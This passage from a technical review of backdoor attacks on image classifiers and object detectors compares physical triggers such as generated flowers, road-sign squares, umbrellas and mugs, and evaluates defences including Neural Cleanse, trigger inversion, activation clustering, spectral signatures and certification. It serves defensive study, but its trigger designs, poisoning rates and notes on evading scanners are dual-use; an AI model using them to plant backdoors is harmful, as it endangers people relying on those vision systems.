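The second pattern seems to need a well-planted backdoor, rather than being an adversarial patch that would have fooled an untouched network anyway. In another of their experiments, which hid a much smaller noise pattern in the training pictures, a printed patch of the same 1% size succeeded only 6.5% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the two patches were not identical.

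Some patches still work after a picture is printed and photographed. For comparison, Ning and colleagues tested an ordinary visible patch of 44 by 44 pixels on the same ten classes. At a poisoning rate of 2%, it succeeded 71.3% of the time digitally and 68.1% of the time through a camera. That network had been trained with cropping, resizing and mirroring.

Varying the training pictures can also weaken an attack. In a repeat of the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues at the same poisoning rate, the digital success rate fell from 59.2% to 21.4% when the victim's training cropped and resized the pictures. The attack depends on faint, precisely placed changes to the training pictures, and ordinary data preparation damages them.

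### Flowers from an image generator

In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to get the variety of real photographs without taking any. Their method, VSSC, uses a language model to suggest objects that would look natural with the dataset's classes. An image-editing model then adds the chosen object to each picture, varying its shape, size and position, and another model checks that the object is there and fits the scene.

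The experiments used 15 dog breeds from ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixel images, a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%. The target class was "Maltese dog" and the main trigger was a red flower. The robustness test used photographs of printed test images that contained the trigger.

| Trigger | Success, digital | Success, printed and photographed | Clean accuracy, printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
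| Black-and-white grid (BadNets) | 99.6% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Faint image blended over the picture | 97.3% | 26.2% | 83.3% |
| Faint stripes | 83.6% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Invisible pattern, different in each picture | 99.4% | 0.0% | 81.0% |
| Slight warping | 99.6% | 76.2% | 33.3% |
| Generated red flower | 95.7% | 97.6% | 92.9% |

The black-and-white grid went from working almost perfectly as a trigger to being useless, and the network gave the correct breed for 81% of the photographs that contained it. In the warping attack, the network still often answered "Maltese", but it recognised only a third of the clean photographs, so those answers may have little to do with the trigger.

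All the percentages in the last two columns are multiples of 1/42, so the test probably used 42 photographs. If so, the flower failed in one photograph, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 88% to more than 99%. The difference between the flower and the grid is far too large to be chance.

A printed picture is still an easy test, because its flower came from the same generator as the flowers in the training data. Wang and colleagues also photographed dogs with real objects, taking 100 pictures for each trigger, and did the same for a dataset of 11 kinds of food.

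| Real object | 5% poisoned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower (dogs) | 65% | 79% | 83% | 89% |
| Harness (dogs) | 61% | 70% | 79% | 83% |
| Nuts (food) | 60% | 71% | 80% | 81% |
| Strawberry (food) | 62% | 69% | 72% | 83% |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the flower trigger succeeded about 30 percentage points less often with real flowers than with generated ones. Adding more poisoned pictures closed much of the gap, presumably because the network was trained on more kinds of flower. Even a 65% success rate is substantial, because the trigger is a whole category of object and the real flowers did not have to match any in the training data.

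The quality of the edited pictures also affected how well triggers worked in real scenes. Flowers and other objects added by image-editing models worked better than objects pasted in the conventional way, and newer editing models gave better results than older ones. Better image generators should therefore make physical triggers easier to train.

The method is harder to extend to all of ImageNet because few objects would look natural with all 1,000 classes. A flower looks reasonable beside a dog but odd on a lorry, and a harness on a lorry makes no sense. When Wang and colleagues used ten classes of animals and vehicles, they had to accept unnatural pictures or leave the vehicles unpoisoned.

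One face verification test helps explain when a simple printed pattern can work. A paper chessboard attached to people's faces succeeded 68.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the digital version. Unlike dog photographs, the face images were first aligned to a standard position and size, which kept the chessboard close to where it appeared in training.

### Road signs, umbrellas and mugs

Most of the newest physical tests use object detectors, which draw and label a box around each object in a picture. According to *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), Bao Gia Doan and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors trained on synthetic triggers transferred poorly to real traffic signs. Doan and colleagues addressed this by adding images of real triggers to the training pictures.

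Dunnett and colleagues tested this on four detectors, using a blue square as the trigger. They compared images of signs with a digitally pasted square to photographs of real signs with a physical one. The wrong-label results below are for BadDet, a 2022 attack that alters only the training data. The results for making detectors miss a sign are for BadDet+, which also changes the training loss.

| Detector | Wrong label, pasted | Wrong label, real | Correct label also given, real | Disappears, pasted | Disappears, real |
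|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93% | 80% | 81% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 96% | 94% | 99% | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 94% | 80% | 22% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 97% | 82% | 22% | 93% | 66% |

The wrong-label attack transferred better than Doan and colleagues' finding suggests: its success rate fell by 2 to 15 percentage points. But a detector can give the same sign two labels. Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's label for 94% of the real signs and the correct label for 99%, so in nearly every case the backdoor added a false label without removing the correct one. Making the detector miss the sign entirely is a stricter test, and that attack's success rate fell by 13 to 34 points.

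Doan and colleagues' own wrong-label attack succeeded more often on real signs than on pasted squares with all four detectors. With FCOS, its success rate was 60% on pasted squares and 77% on real signs. This supports their case for using real triggers in training, although BadDet had a higher success rate on real signs in every comparison.

*CIS-BA* (2025) avoids the transfer problem by using an arrangement of objects, a person under an umbrella, as its trigger. The attacker changes the labels of photographs that already show this arrangement and leaves the images unedited. In the COCO dataset, 1,779 of the 118,287 training pictures (1.5%) show it. The detectors learned to label the person as a stop sign or to miss the person.

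The trigger had reported success rates above 95% in nine videos with different lighting, viewing angles and distances of 1 to 17 metres. This is probably largely because an umbrella overhead keeps its position relative to the person in sun or shade. The videos contain 17,100 frames, but at 60 frames per second that is less than five minutes. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the test is closer to nine trials than to 17,100.

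Varied training also helped in *DETOUR* (2026), which used photographs of a mug taken from several sides and pasted into training pictures at different sizes and positions. The paper compared the mug with an ordinary patch that always appeared in the top left corner during training. In an attack that relabels every object as a person, both triggers succeeded about 85% of the time in that corner. Averaged over positions across the whole picture, the mug succeeded 82.6% of the time and the patch 4.5%.

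The researchers also measured the effect of distance by resizing a patch. A patch trained at 50 pixels wide succeeded 87% of the time at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. Enlarging a trigger evidently reduces its success less than shrinking it does, perhaps because shrinking removes the details that identify it. Software pasted the triggers into all of these test pictures, so the rates measure robustness to position and size, not to being photographed.

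### What detectors can tell us about classifiers

Detectors and classifiers often share early layers. DETOUR's detector, for example, starts with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Detector findings about how cameras alter triggers and how varied training pictures help should therefore apply to classifiers too. They also agree with what Li and colleagues found with classifiers on much smaller pictures.

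Success rates measured on detectors don't carry over to classifiers, because detectors usually take larger images, which keep more of a small trigger's detail. A road sign that spans 5% of an image's width is 32 pixels wide in the 640-pixel input that DETOUR uses, but 11 pixels wide in a classifier's 224-pixel input. A sticker a tenth as wide as the sign would be about three pixels wide in the larger input and one pixel wide in the smaller.

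A classifier also gives one label for the whole image. Where Faster R-CNN reported both a false sign and the true one, a classifier would return only one label, and the detection results don't show which it would be. Making an object disappear has no direct equivalent either, because an ImageNet classifier always outputs one of its 1,000 classes.

The umbrella attack would be harder to plant in a classifier. The attacker found pictures to relabel by using the coordinates of the boxes around each person and umbrella, and ImageNet's single classification label per picture doesn't include those coordinates.

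## Searching a finished model for a trigger

Someone who downloads a classifier usually has the model and some clean pictures, but no training data and no example of the trigger. One way to check such a model is trigger inversion, which searches, for each label, for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to pictures of every class. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, it may be the target class of a backdoor.

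### Neural Cleanse

The first method of this kind came from Wang, Yao and colleagues in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). It describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask *m*, which gives each position a number between 0 and 1. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces the picture:

*x*′(*i*, *j*, *c*) = (1 − *m*(*i*, *j*)) *x*(*i*, *j*, *c*) + *m*(*i*, *j*) Δ(*i*, *j*, *c*)

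For a white single-pixel trigger, the mask is 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere, and the pattern is white at that position. Because mask values can be fractions, an optimiser can adjust the mask and pattern gradually, as it adjusts weights in training, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

For each class *t*, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

L(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + λ Σ *m*(*i*, *j*)

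averaged over the clean pictures. The first term is low when the changed pictures get the label *t*. The second is the size of the mask, so it rewards small triggers. The program adjusts λ as it goes to keep the success rate above 99%.

The search produces one mask size *s* per class, and an outlier test then compares them. Let *M* be the median size and *D* the median distance of the sizes from *M*. The anomaly index of a class is

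|*s* − *M*| / (1.4826 *D*)

where the constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

If *M* is 1,000 pixels and *D* is 200, the denominator is 297. A single-pixel trigger then scores 999/297 = 3.4, and the test flags its target class. An object that needs a mask of 500 pixels scores 1.7, so the test does not flag its target class.

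The score also has an upper limit, because no mask can be smaller than zero. If *D* is more than about a third of *M*, even a single-pixel trigger scores below 2. The test could therefore miss a tiny trigger in a network where mask sizes vary a lot among the clean classes, although anyone reading the list of masks would notice a class that needs only one pixel.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this procedure searches for the smallest adversarial patch. It works only if a class without a backdoor requires a large patch and a backdoored class requires a small one, an assumption they say the papers on such methods never state. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives a counterexample from CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse found a "trigger" for the class "airplane" that nobody had planted and that looked like an actual aeroplane.

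### Results with small digital triggers

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. In four, the trigger was a white square covering roughly 1% of the picture. The other two came from the TrojanNN attack, which computes its pattern to excite chosen units, and their triggers covered 7%. The index was above 3 for all six networks and below 2 for all the clean versions. The recovered masks were smaller than the real triggers, sometimes by a factor of ten.

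| Network | Input size | Real trigger, pixels | Recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 32 × 32 | 16 | 15 |
| Faces from YouTube | 55 × 47 | 25 | 23 |
| Faces of public figures | 224 × 224 | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, TrojanNN square | 224 × 224 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, TrojanNN watermark | 224 × 224 | 3,598 | 574 |

The recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the real one for the white squares, but for TrojanNN it appeared elsewhere and looked different, though it still activated the backdoor. A recovered trigger is therefore good evidence that a model has a weakness, but it doesn't reliably show what the attacker used.

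The test also raised false alarms. In the YouTube network, which has 1,283 classes, it flagged the real target and 23 classes that the backdoor did not target. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because those 23 classes are easier to attack than the rest, but the owner still has 24 classes to investigate.

Pang and colleagues compared several scanners on eight attacks, all using an opaque 3-by-3-pixel trigger. The table gives averages over ten models per attack. Overlap is the number of pixels that the real and recovered triggers share, divided by the number in either. ABS, a scanner by Liu, Lee and colleagues, stimulates individual units to find any that push the output strongly towards one class.

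| Attack | Neural Cleanse index | Recovered mask (real size 9) | Overlap | ABS index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 4.98 | 0.55 | 3.02 |
| TrojanNN | 2.69 | 4.65 | 0.70 | 4.16 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 2.48 | 2.64 | 0.89 | 4.10 |
| Targeted Backdoor | 2.44 | 3.53 | – | 15.55 |
| Latent Backdoor | 2.12 | 7.52 | 0.21 | 2.88 |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 2.67 | 5.84 | 0.42 | 8.45 |
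| Input-Model Co-optimization | 1.66 | 8.63 | 0.13 | 3.15 |
| Extra module added to the network | 0.04 | 35.16 | 0.00 | – |

Neural Cleanse's average anomaly index was above the detection threshold of 2 for six of the eight attacks, but it may have missed some models. For Latent Backdoor, the standard deviation was 0.20, so perhaps a quarter of the models scored below 2. ABS detected backdoors better but recovered triggers less accurately, with masks of 16 to 18 pixels.

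The last attack in the table adds a separate module that overrides the network when it detects the exact trigger. Neural Cleanse probably failed there because an almost-correct trigger has no effect, which leaves the optimiser no gradient to follow.

None of these tests used a single-pixel trigger. A one-pixel trigger should stand out more than a nine-pixel one once the search has found it, but it may be harder to find. If the network responds only to a sharp peak at one position, a half-strength pixel may have no effect, which again leaves the search with no gradient to follow. *Pick your Poison* notes that Neural Cleanse can settle on a poor solution and miss even the patch triggers it was designed to find.

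Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran Neural Cleanse on a full-ImageNet ResNet18 with their nine-pixel "hen" backdoor, and it clearly found a small trigger. They then trained a backdoored model to evade the detector, and Neural Cleanse could not distinguish this model from a clean one.

### Why objects are harder to find

Physical objects differ from small digital triggers in several ways that matter to the search, most obviously in size. Sunglasses or a bandana can cover thousands of pixels, about as many as an ordinary adversarial patch needs to make the model predict a class that has no backdoor.

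The requirement that a mask change the label of 99% of pictures also hinders the search. If a real object activates the backdoor in 75% of photographs, a mask that only reproduces the object fails the requirement, so the search has to enlarge the mask until nearly every picture changes label.

A trigger object that can appear anywhere in the image is not necessarily harder to find, because if the backdoor responds to it in any position, the search needs to try only one. The Targeted Backdoor in Pang and colleagues' test used random positions, and Neural Cleanse still scored it at 2.44. Position matters more when the object has to sit on something else. Sunglasses go over the eyes, which are in a different place in each photograph, so no fixed mask fits all the photographs.

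The Chicago group tested this on its face recognition networks in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. Three of the researchers had also worked on Neural Cleanse.

| Object | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% |
| White tape | 30% |
| Sunglasses | 10% |
| Bandana | 0% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% |

Neural Cleanse flagged 10 of the 60 models, which covered six objects with ten models each, one for each target person. Size explains some of this result, since the bandana is large and the dots are small, but the tattoos are also small and Neural Cleanse missed all of them. A tattoo moves with the face, which may be why a fixed mask did not work. A median over only ten classes is also a rough basis for an outlier test.

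The dot stickers show that searches of this kind can detect some physical triggers, although Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that such searches cannot do so "by construction". An object that is small, bright and simple enough can behave much like a digital patch. An owner still can't take a clean result as evidence that no physical trigger exists.

Inversion methods miss some triggers for other reasons. Guo and colleagues note that these methods assume a trigger works on pictures from any class. The tennis ball in Dao and colleagues' experiment was meant to work only on cats, so a search for a trigger that turns every picture into a koala might miss it. Abbasi and colleagues add that inversion can miss triggers that are large, spread out or different in each picture.

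### The cost of 1,000 classes

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every class, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes. On the YouTube network, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. For larger networks, they report up to 17 days. If that refers to their face networks with 2,622 classes and 224 by 224 inputs, each class took about 9 minutes. At that rate, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take six and a half days. Newer processors are faster, and an owner can divide the classes among several of them.

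Wang and colleagues also shortened the search. After about ten rounds of optimisation, the set of classes with the smallest masks had mostly stopped changing, so they completed the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks. They used another 100 random classes to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. On the YouTube network, the shorter search found the real target in 1.3 hours instead of 5.2 and reduced the false alarms from 23 to 9.

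Scanners are still slow enough to affect how researchers test them. *DF-LoGiT* (2026), which studies backdoors in vision transformers, ran Neural Cleanse on only 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to save time, always including the true target. A model owner who doesn't know the target and picks 100 classes at random would include it one time in ten. Even with the target included, Neural Cleanse did not identify it, because the backdoor required a combination of patterns.

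Other scanners avoid the search over classes. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) feed a set of fixed test patterns to the network and judge from its outputs whether it has a backdoor. This takes only a few runs of the model, but it doesn't reveal the trigger. Faster scanners can also be less accurate. Pang and colleagues measured about 30 minutes per model for Neural Cleanse, 7 minutes for DeepInspect and 46 seconds for NeuronInspect. On every attack, the two faster scanners had an average anomaly index below 2, the usual cutoff for flagging a backdoor.

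### Trying every pixel

For a single-pixel trigger, an owner could skip the optimiser and simply try every possibility. The input has 50,176 positions. Setting each colour channel to either 0 or 255 gives eight extreme colours, including black and white. Testing each combination on 20 pictures takes

50,176 × 8 × 20 = 8,028,160 model runs

Testing about 8 million pictures would take 67 minutes at 2,000 pictures a second, and a network ten times slower would need 11 hours. These are estimates, not measurements from a reported experiment.

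Each run gives the model's predicted class out of all 1,000, so one search covers them all. A trigger with a 99% success rate would give nearly all 20 pictures the same label. False alarms should be extremely rare. If a harmless pixel change moves a picture to one particular wrong class 1% of the time, independently for each picture, the chance that it moves at least 15 of the 20 there is about 10⁻²⁶, which is negligible even across 400 million combinations of position, colour and class. Pang and colleagues report that backdoored models often have one pixel change that works on most pictures, while clean models do not.

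The owner could speed up the search by first trying each combination on two pictures from different classes and keeping only those that change both predictions to the same new label. This takes about 7 minutes, and a trigger with a 99% success rate has a 98% chance of being kept.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The trigger has a fixed position. If it works in many positions, the search is easier, because any of them will reveal it.
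- Its colour is extreme, or the network also responds to an extreme version of it. Trying five levels per channel would mean 125 colours and take 17 hours.
- It works on pictures from almost any class.
- The owner changes the pixel after the picture has been reduced to 224 by 224. Changing one pixel of the original file would be far too weak.
- It is really one pixel. Trying every pair of pixels with the same eight colours would take about 25 years.

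Deng and Zhou's trigger for vision transformers violates the first two assumptions because its position and colour depend on the picture. A white pixel at one fixed position would activate the backdoor only in pictures that are dark there, so the owner would have to look for a label that the model assigns to perhaps half the pictures instead of nearly all.

### Can someone list the objects?

An owner could try the same approach with objects. If a collection has 1,000 kinds of object in ten versions each, pasting each version into 20 pictures at every combination of 100 positions, five sizes and 20 angles would require 2 billion model runs. At 2,000 runs a second, this would take about 12 days, which a company could afford.

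An owner can test every fixed single-pixel trigger with an extreme colour by trying eight colours at each of 50,176 positions, but no list of objects covers everything an attacker might choose. A search that includes green mugs will not necessarily find a backdoor that responds to one brand of toy robot. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs an assumption, and here the owner has to assume that the trigger resembles something on the list.

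Physical triggers are easier to search for in face recognition because people wear only a few kinds of accessory on their faces. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora backdoored 50 networks, each with a different pair of sunglasses, hat, bow tie, mask or fake moustache. They then searched a collection of 50 similar accessories, none identical to the real triggers.

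The search has two stages. The first recovers a pattern by inversion, much as Neural Cleanse does, but adds a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which favours shapes that look more like objects. The second finds the position and size at which each accessory best matches that pattern, pastes the accessory there and measures how often the network gives the target label. The brute-force alternative pastes every accessory at many positions and sizes.

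| Test | Two-stage search | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| 50 accessories | 74% | 56% |
| 50 accessories and 101 unrelated objects | 68% | 38% |
| Trigger made of two accessories worn together | 20% | 0% |

The percentages show how often the top five results included the right type and colour of accessory. The search was more likely to find a trigger that worked than to identify the right accessory. With the 50 accessories, the best match activated the backdoor more than 80% of the time in 92% of the networks.

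These results assume that the owner knows the target class. In a separate test without that knowledge, on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, the method flagged 94% of the backdoored networks and 50% of the clean ones. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about 2% of flagged networks would be backdoored. Raj, Pal and Arora suggest that the false alarms reveal weaknesses that arose by accident. That may be true, but it doesn't help an owner check for tampering. Software pasted in all the triggers, and the faces were aligned, so searching for real objects in ImageNet scenes would be harder.

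### Can people recognise the trigger?

A scanner can also produce pictures of the features a model responds to strongly and let a person interpret them, instead of comparing candidates automatically. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this on a 1,000-class ImageNet ResNet50 in which they had planted 12 backdoors. Planting them lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

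| Type of trigger | Triggers | Training pictures altered or relabelled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 64 by 64 pixels | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

For the natural-object triggers, Casper and colleagues relabelled about 850 pictures per trigger that already showed the object, much as Wenger and colleagues had done with ten classes. These triggers can work in a full ImageNet classifier, but their lower success rates show that they are much less reliable than patches.

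Casper and colleagues compared nine tools that build pictures to make a classifier output a chosen label. One was TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse that adds penalties on the recovered trigger. Others optimised a picture to excite a single unit or designed an adversarial patch. The most realistic pictures came from tools that adjusted the internal settings of an image generator. A related tool, SNAFUE, searched a collection of natural pictures for ones that the network represented similarly to these synthetic patches.

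For each backdoor, 100 people per tool looked at that tool's pictures and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people chose correctly no more than half the time with any single tool. TABOR was among the worst, although Casper and colleagues had first confirmed that it could recover triggers of a few pixels. The generator-based tools and SNAFUE were among the best. People scored highest when shown the pictures from all nine tools, but the difference was not statistically significant.

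None of the tools worked well for the style triggers. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) explain that inversion methods limit a trigger's size in pixels, while a change of style affects the whole picture. The size limit can't be the only obstacle, because TABOR still failed on these triggers when Casper and colleagues let it change the whole picture.

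The test was easier than a real investigation because the tools were given the target class, which a real owner would have to find among 1,000 classes, and people chose from a short list that contained the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that planted backdoors are unusually strong associations, so accidental faults may be harder to find.

They also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most affect its label. Even when given pictures that contained the trigger, most of the tools struggled to outperform a simple edge detector at locating it.

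Casper, Yun and colleagues describe a follow-up competition in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024). The entries set a new record on the 2023 test, but the organisers conclude that it is still difficult to help people identify triggers reliably.

### Guarantees against small changes

A search can miss a trigger. Certification proves that no change below a certain size can alter the label the model gives a particular picture, so a trigger that makes a smaller change than that cannot work on that picture.

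One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most frequent label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and at least a share *p* of the noisy copies get the winning label, no change shorter than

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* below it. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, *R* is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Turning a mid-grey pixel white is a change of length 0.87, so the proof covers it. Turning a black pixel white has length √3 = 1.73, so the proof does not. Doubling the noise would cover both, but noise that strong hides most of the picture and makes the classifier much less accurate.

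Smoothing does little against triggers outside its guaranteed range. When Pang and colleagues applied it to their 3 by 3 triggers, the attack success rate fell by at most half a percentage point for seven of the eight attacks. The exception was the attack that needs an exact copy of its trigger.

Certificates can also limit the number of changed pixels instead of the length of the change. This kind of certificate suits a single-pixel trigger better, since a proof for one pixel covers every position and colour. The exhaustive search above tries only eight colours on 20 pictures, so it is not such a proof. Trying all 16.8 million colours at every position would take about 13 years per picture.

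Objects are far too large for these limits. A 22-by-22-pixel mug covers 1,452 colour values. If each changes by 0.3, the length of the change is 11.4, about ten times the radius in the example. A classifier shouldn't ignore changes that large, because changing the same number of pixels could turn one animal into another. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make a similar point about small changes, noting that a horizontal line at the top of a "1" can turn it into a different digit.

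With a physical trigger, there may be no clean picture to compare, because the camera records the goose and the toy together. A certificate for that photograph guarantees only that slightly different versions of it get the same label. If the backdoored model classifies the goose as a hen, the certificate guarantees that same wrong label for those versions too.

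## Catching triggers in training data, training code and inputs

Searching a finished model for a backdoor is hard partly because the owner has no example of the trigger. An owner who also has the training data may have hundreds of examples without knowing which images they are, and an owner who runs the model can see every input. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned images in the training set. STRIP and SentiNet check each new input to the model.

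| Method | What the owner checks | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Training pictures, one class at a time | Poisoned and clean pictures form separate groups inside the network |
| Spectral signatures | Training pictures, one class at a time | Poisoned pictures are a distant minority of their class |
| STRIP | Each new picture | The trigger still works when another picture is blended in |
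| SentiNet | Each new picture | The trigger is a small region that works on other pictures too |

### Two groups under one label

Both data-screening methods begin by training a network on the suspect data, so the network learns the backdoor too. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that such a network labels a real hen "hen" because of the bird's own features, but labels a poisoned goose "hen" because of goose features plus the trigger. The two kinds of picture should therefore produce different activations in the last hidden layer, whose outputs feed the class scores.

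To find this difference, they record that layer's outputs for every picture with a given label and reduce them to ten numbers per picture. They then split the pictures into two groups with k-means, which puts each picture in the group whose average is closest.

K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the owner still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. A quick test is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while in digit classes with 15% poison the smaller group held 15% of the pictures. A slower but more reliable test is to retrain the network without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. The retrained network should still classify real hens as hens but should classify poisoned geese as geese.

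The clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of pictures of handwritten digits when 10% of each class was poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs with a pasted sticky note. Both datasets are simple, though, and the signs had only five classes.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each picture an outlier score instead. Let *r* be a picture's features in a late layer, *r̄* the average for its class and *v* the direction in which the class's features vary most. The score is

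((*r* − *r̄*) · *v*)²

The owner removes the pictures with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrains from scratch.

The direction *v* is useful because poison creates variation of its own. If Δ is the difference between the average features of the poisoned and clean pictures, and ε is the poisoned share of the class, the mixture adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. When Δ is long enough, *v* points roughly along it. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if

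‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. With 10% of the class poisoned, a gap of 7.7σ is enough to guarantee this. With 1% poisoned, the guarantee requires 24.5σ.

### What they find when the trigger is one pixel

Both methods analyze features after training, and a working backdoor has to amplify the pixel until it can change the label. If the assumption holds, a single pixel should therefore be about as easy to find as a patch, despite its size, as long as the network has learned it well.

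Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with pixels, X shapes and L shapes in random colours and positions. They also chose two single-pixel triggers by hand, a grey pixel that made the model label planes as birds and a brown one that made it label cars as cats. Their list of results doesn't name these two, but the entries below appear to match them.

| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | Success before | Poisoned pictures missed | Success after retraining |
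|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pixel | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| Grey pixel | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Brown pixel | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| Brown pixel | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% |

Spectral signatures removed most of the poisoned examples every time, and the backdoor was gone after retraining. The method missed the most poisoned examples when the backdoor was least effective, which fits the idea that the network exposes the trigger by amplifying it.

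A later test was much less favourable. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) brightened one pixel in each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes by a fixed amount, instead of replacing its colour, and labelled the pictures "bird". The table gives the share of poisoned pictures that each method found and, in brackets, the share of clean pictures across all ten classes that it wrongly flagged.

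| Brightening, in levels out of 255 | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Cluster impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 44% (50%) | 62% (5.7%) | 96% (0.2%) |
| 64 | 47% (50%) | 76% (4.0%) | 98% (0.3%) |
| 102 | 62% (50%) | 85% (3.6%) | 99% (0.4%) |

The researchers set the threshold for spectral signatures so that it flagged half of all clean pictures. Random flagging at that rate would find half the poison, so for the fainter pixels the method was no better than chance. The clustering figures overstate that method's performance because the researchers applied it only to the poisoned class and always picked the right group. Every false alarm was therefore a real bird. At 38 levels, clustering flagged 62% of the poisoned planes but also 57% of the real birds.

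The backdoors worked well at every brightness, so a strong backdoor doesn't guarantee a visible second group. The same researchers report that all three methods did well on the triggers Tran and colleagues had used, which suggests that contrast explains the difference. Guo and colleagues also report that clustering separates the pictures poorly for the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. The white "hen" pixel has far more contrast than these faint ones, so the 2018 results are probably the better guide to triggers like it.

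The third method, cluster impurity, adds a test suited to single-pixel triggers. It groups each class's pictures by their features, blurs each picture by averaging 2 by 2 pixels, and checks how often the network changes its answer. Blurring spreads the trigger pixel over its neighbours, so the network usually classifies poisoned planes as planes again. The method flags a group if the network's answer changes for more than 10% of its pictures. A sticky note or a mug would still be visible after such a light blur, so this test is unlikely to expose a physical trigger.

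### A minority of what?

How well data screening works also depends on how much of the target class is poisoned. Suppose the two groups lie 10 units apart along *v*. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the class average lies 1 unit from the clean group and 9 from the poisoned one, so typical spectral scores are 1 and 81. At 50%, both groups score about 25, so the owner can't use the scores to separate them. At 77%, clean pictures score about 59 and poisoned ones about 5, so the owner would throw out the clean pictures first.

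*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) measured this effect on CIFAR-10. The spectral figure is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Poisoning rate | Share of target class | Spectral signatures | Poison found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 93% | 92% |
| 5% | 33% | 81% | 96% |
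| 10% | 50% | 55% | 0% |

At the two lower rates, every picture that both methods flagged was poisoned. On clean data, the same combination wrongly flagged at least one picture in two out of five runs.

In ImageNet, poisoned pictures reach a dangerous share of the target class at much lower poisoning rates, because each class holds only about 0.1% of the pictures. Poisoned pictures added at a rate of 0.01% make up 9% of the target class, rising to half at 0.1% and 91% at 1%. Deng and Zhou used rates of 0.2% and up for their single-pixel trigger for vision transformers, which is about two thirds of the class at the lowest rate. An owner might spot such an attack without any of these methods, since a "hen" class three times its normal size would stand out in a balanced dataset.

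Spectral signatures also require an estimate of how many images are poisoned. If a defender allows for 65 poisoned images per class in ImageNet and doesn't know which class to suspect, the method removes about 97 images from each class, or about 97,000 in all, and nearly all of them would be clean.

Neither method helps much if the poisoned pictures resemble the target class in the network's internal representations. Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger attack, in which the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. They specified which class to check and let the method flag 135 pictures out of 800, a set that included 100 poisoned ones. Random flagging would have caught about 17 of these. The method caught none for most pairs of classes and almost half in its best case. Dao and colleagues' altered koalas also have correct labels and show no trigger, so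 they may be just as hard to find.

### Blending pictures together

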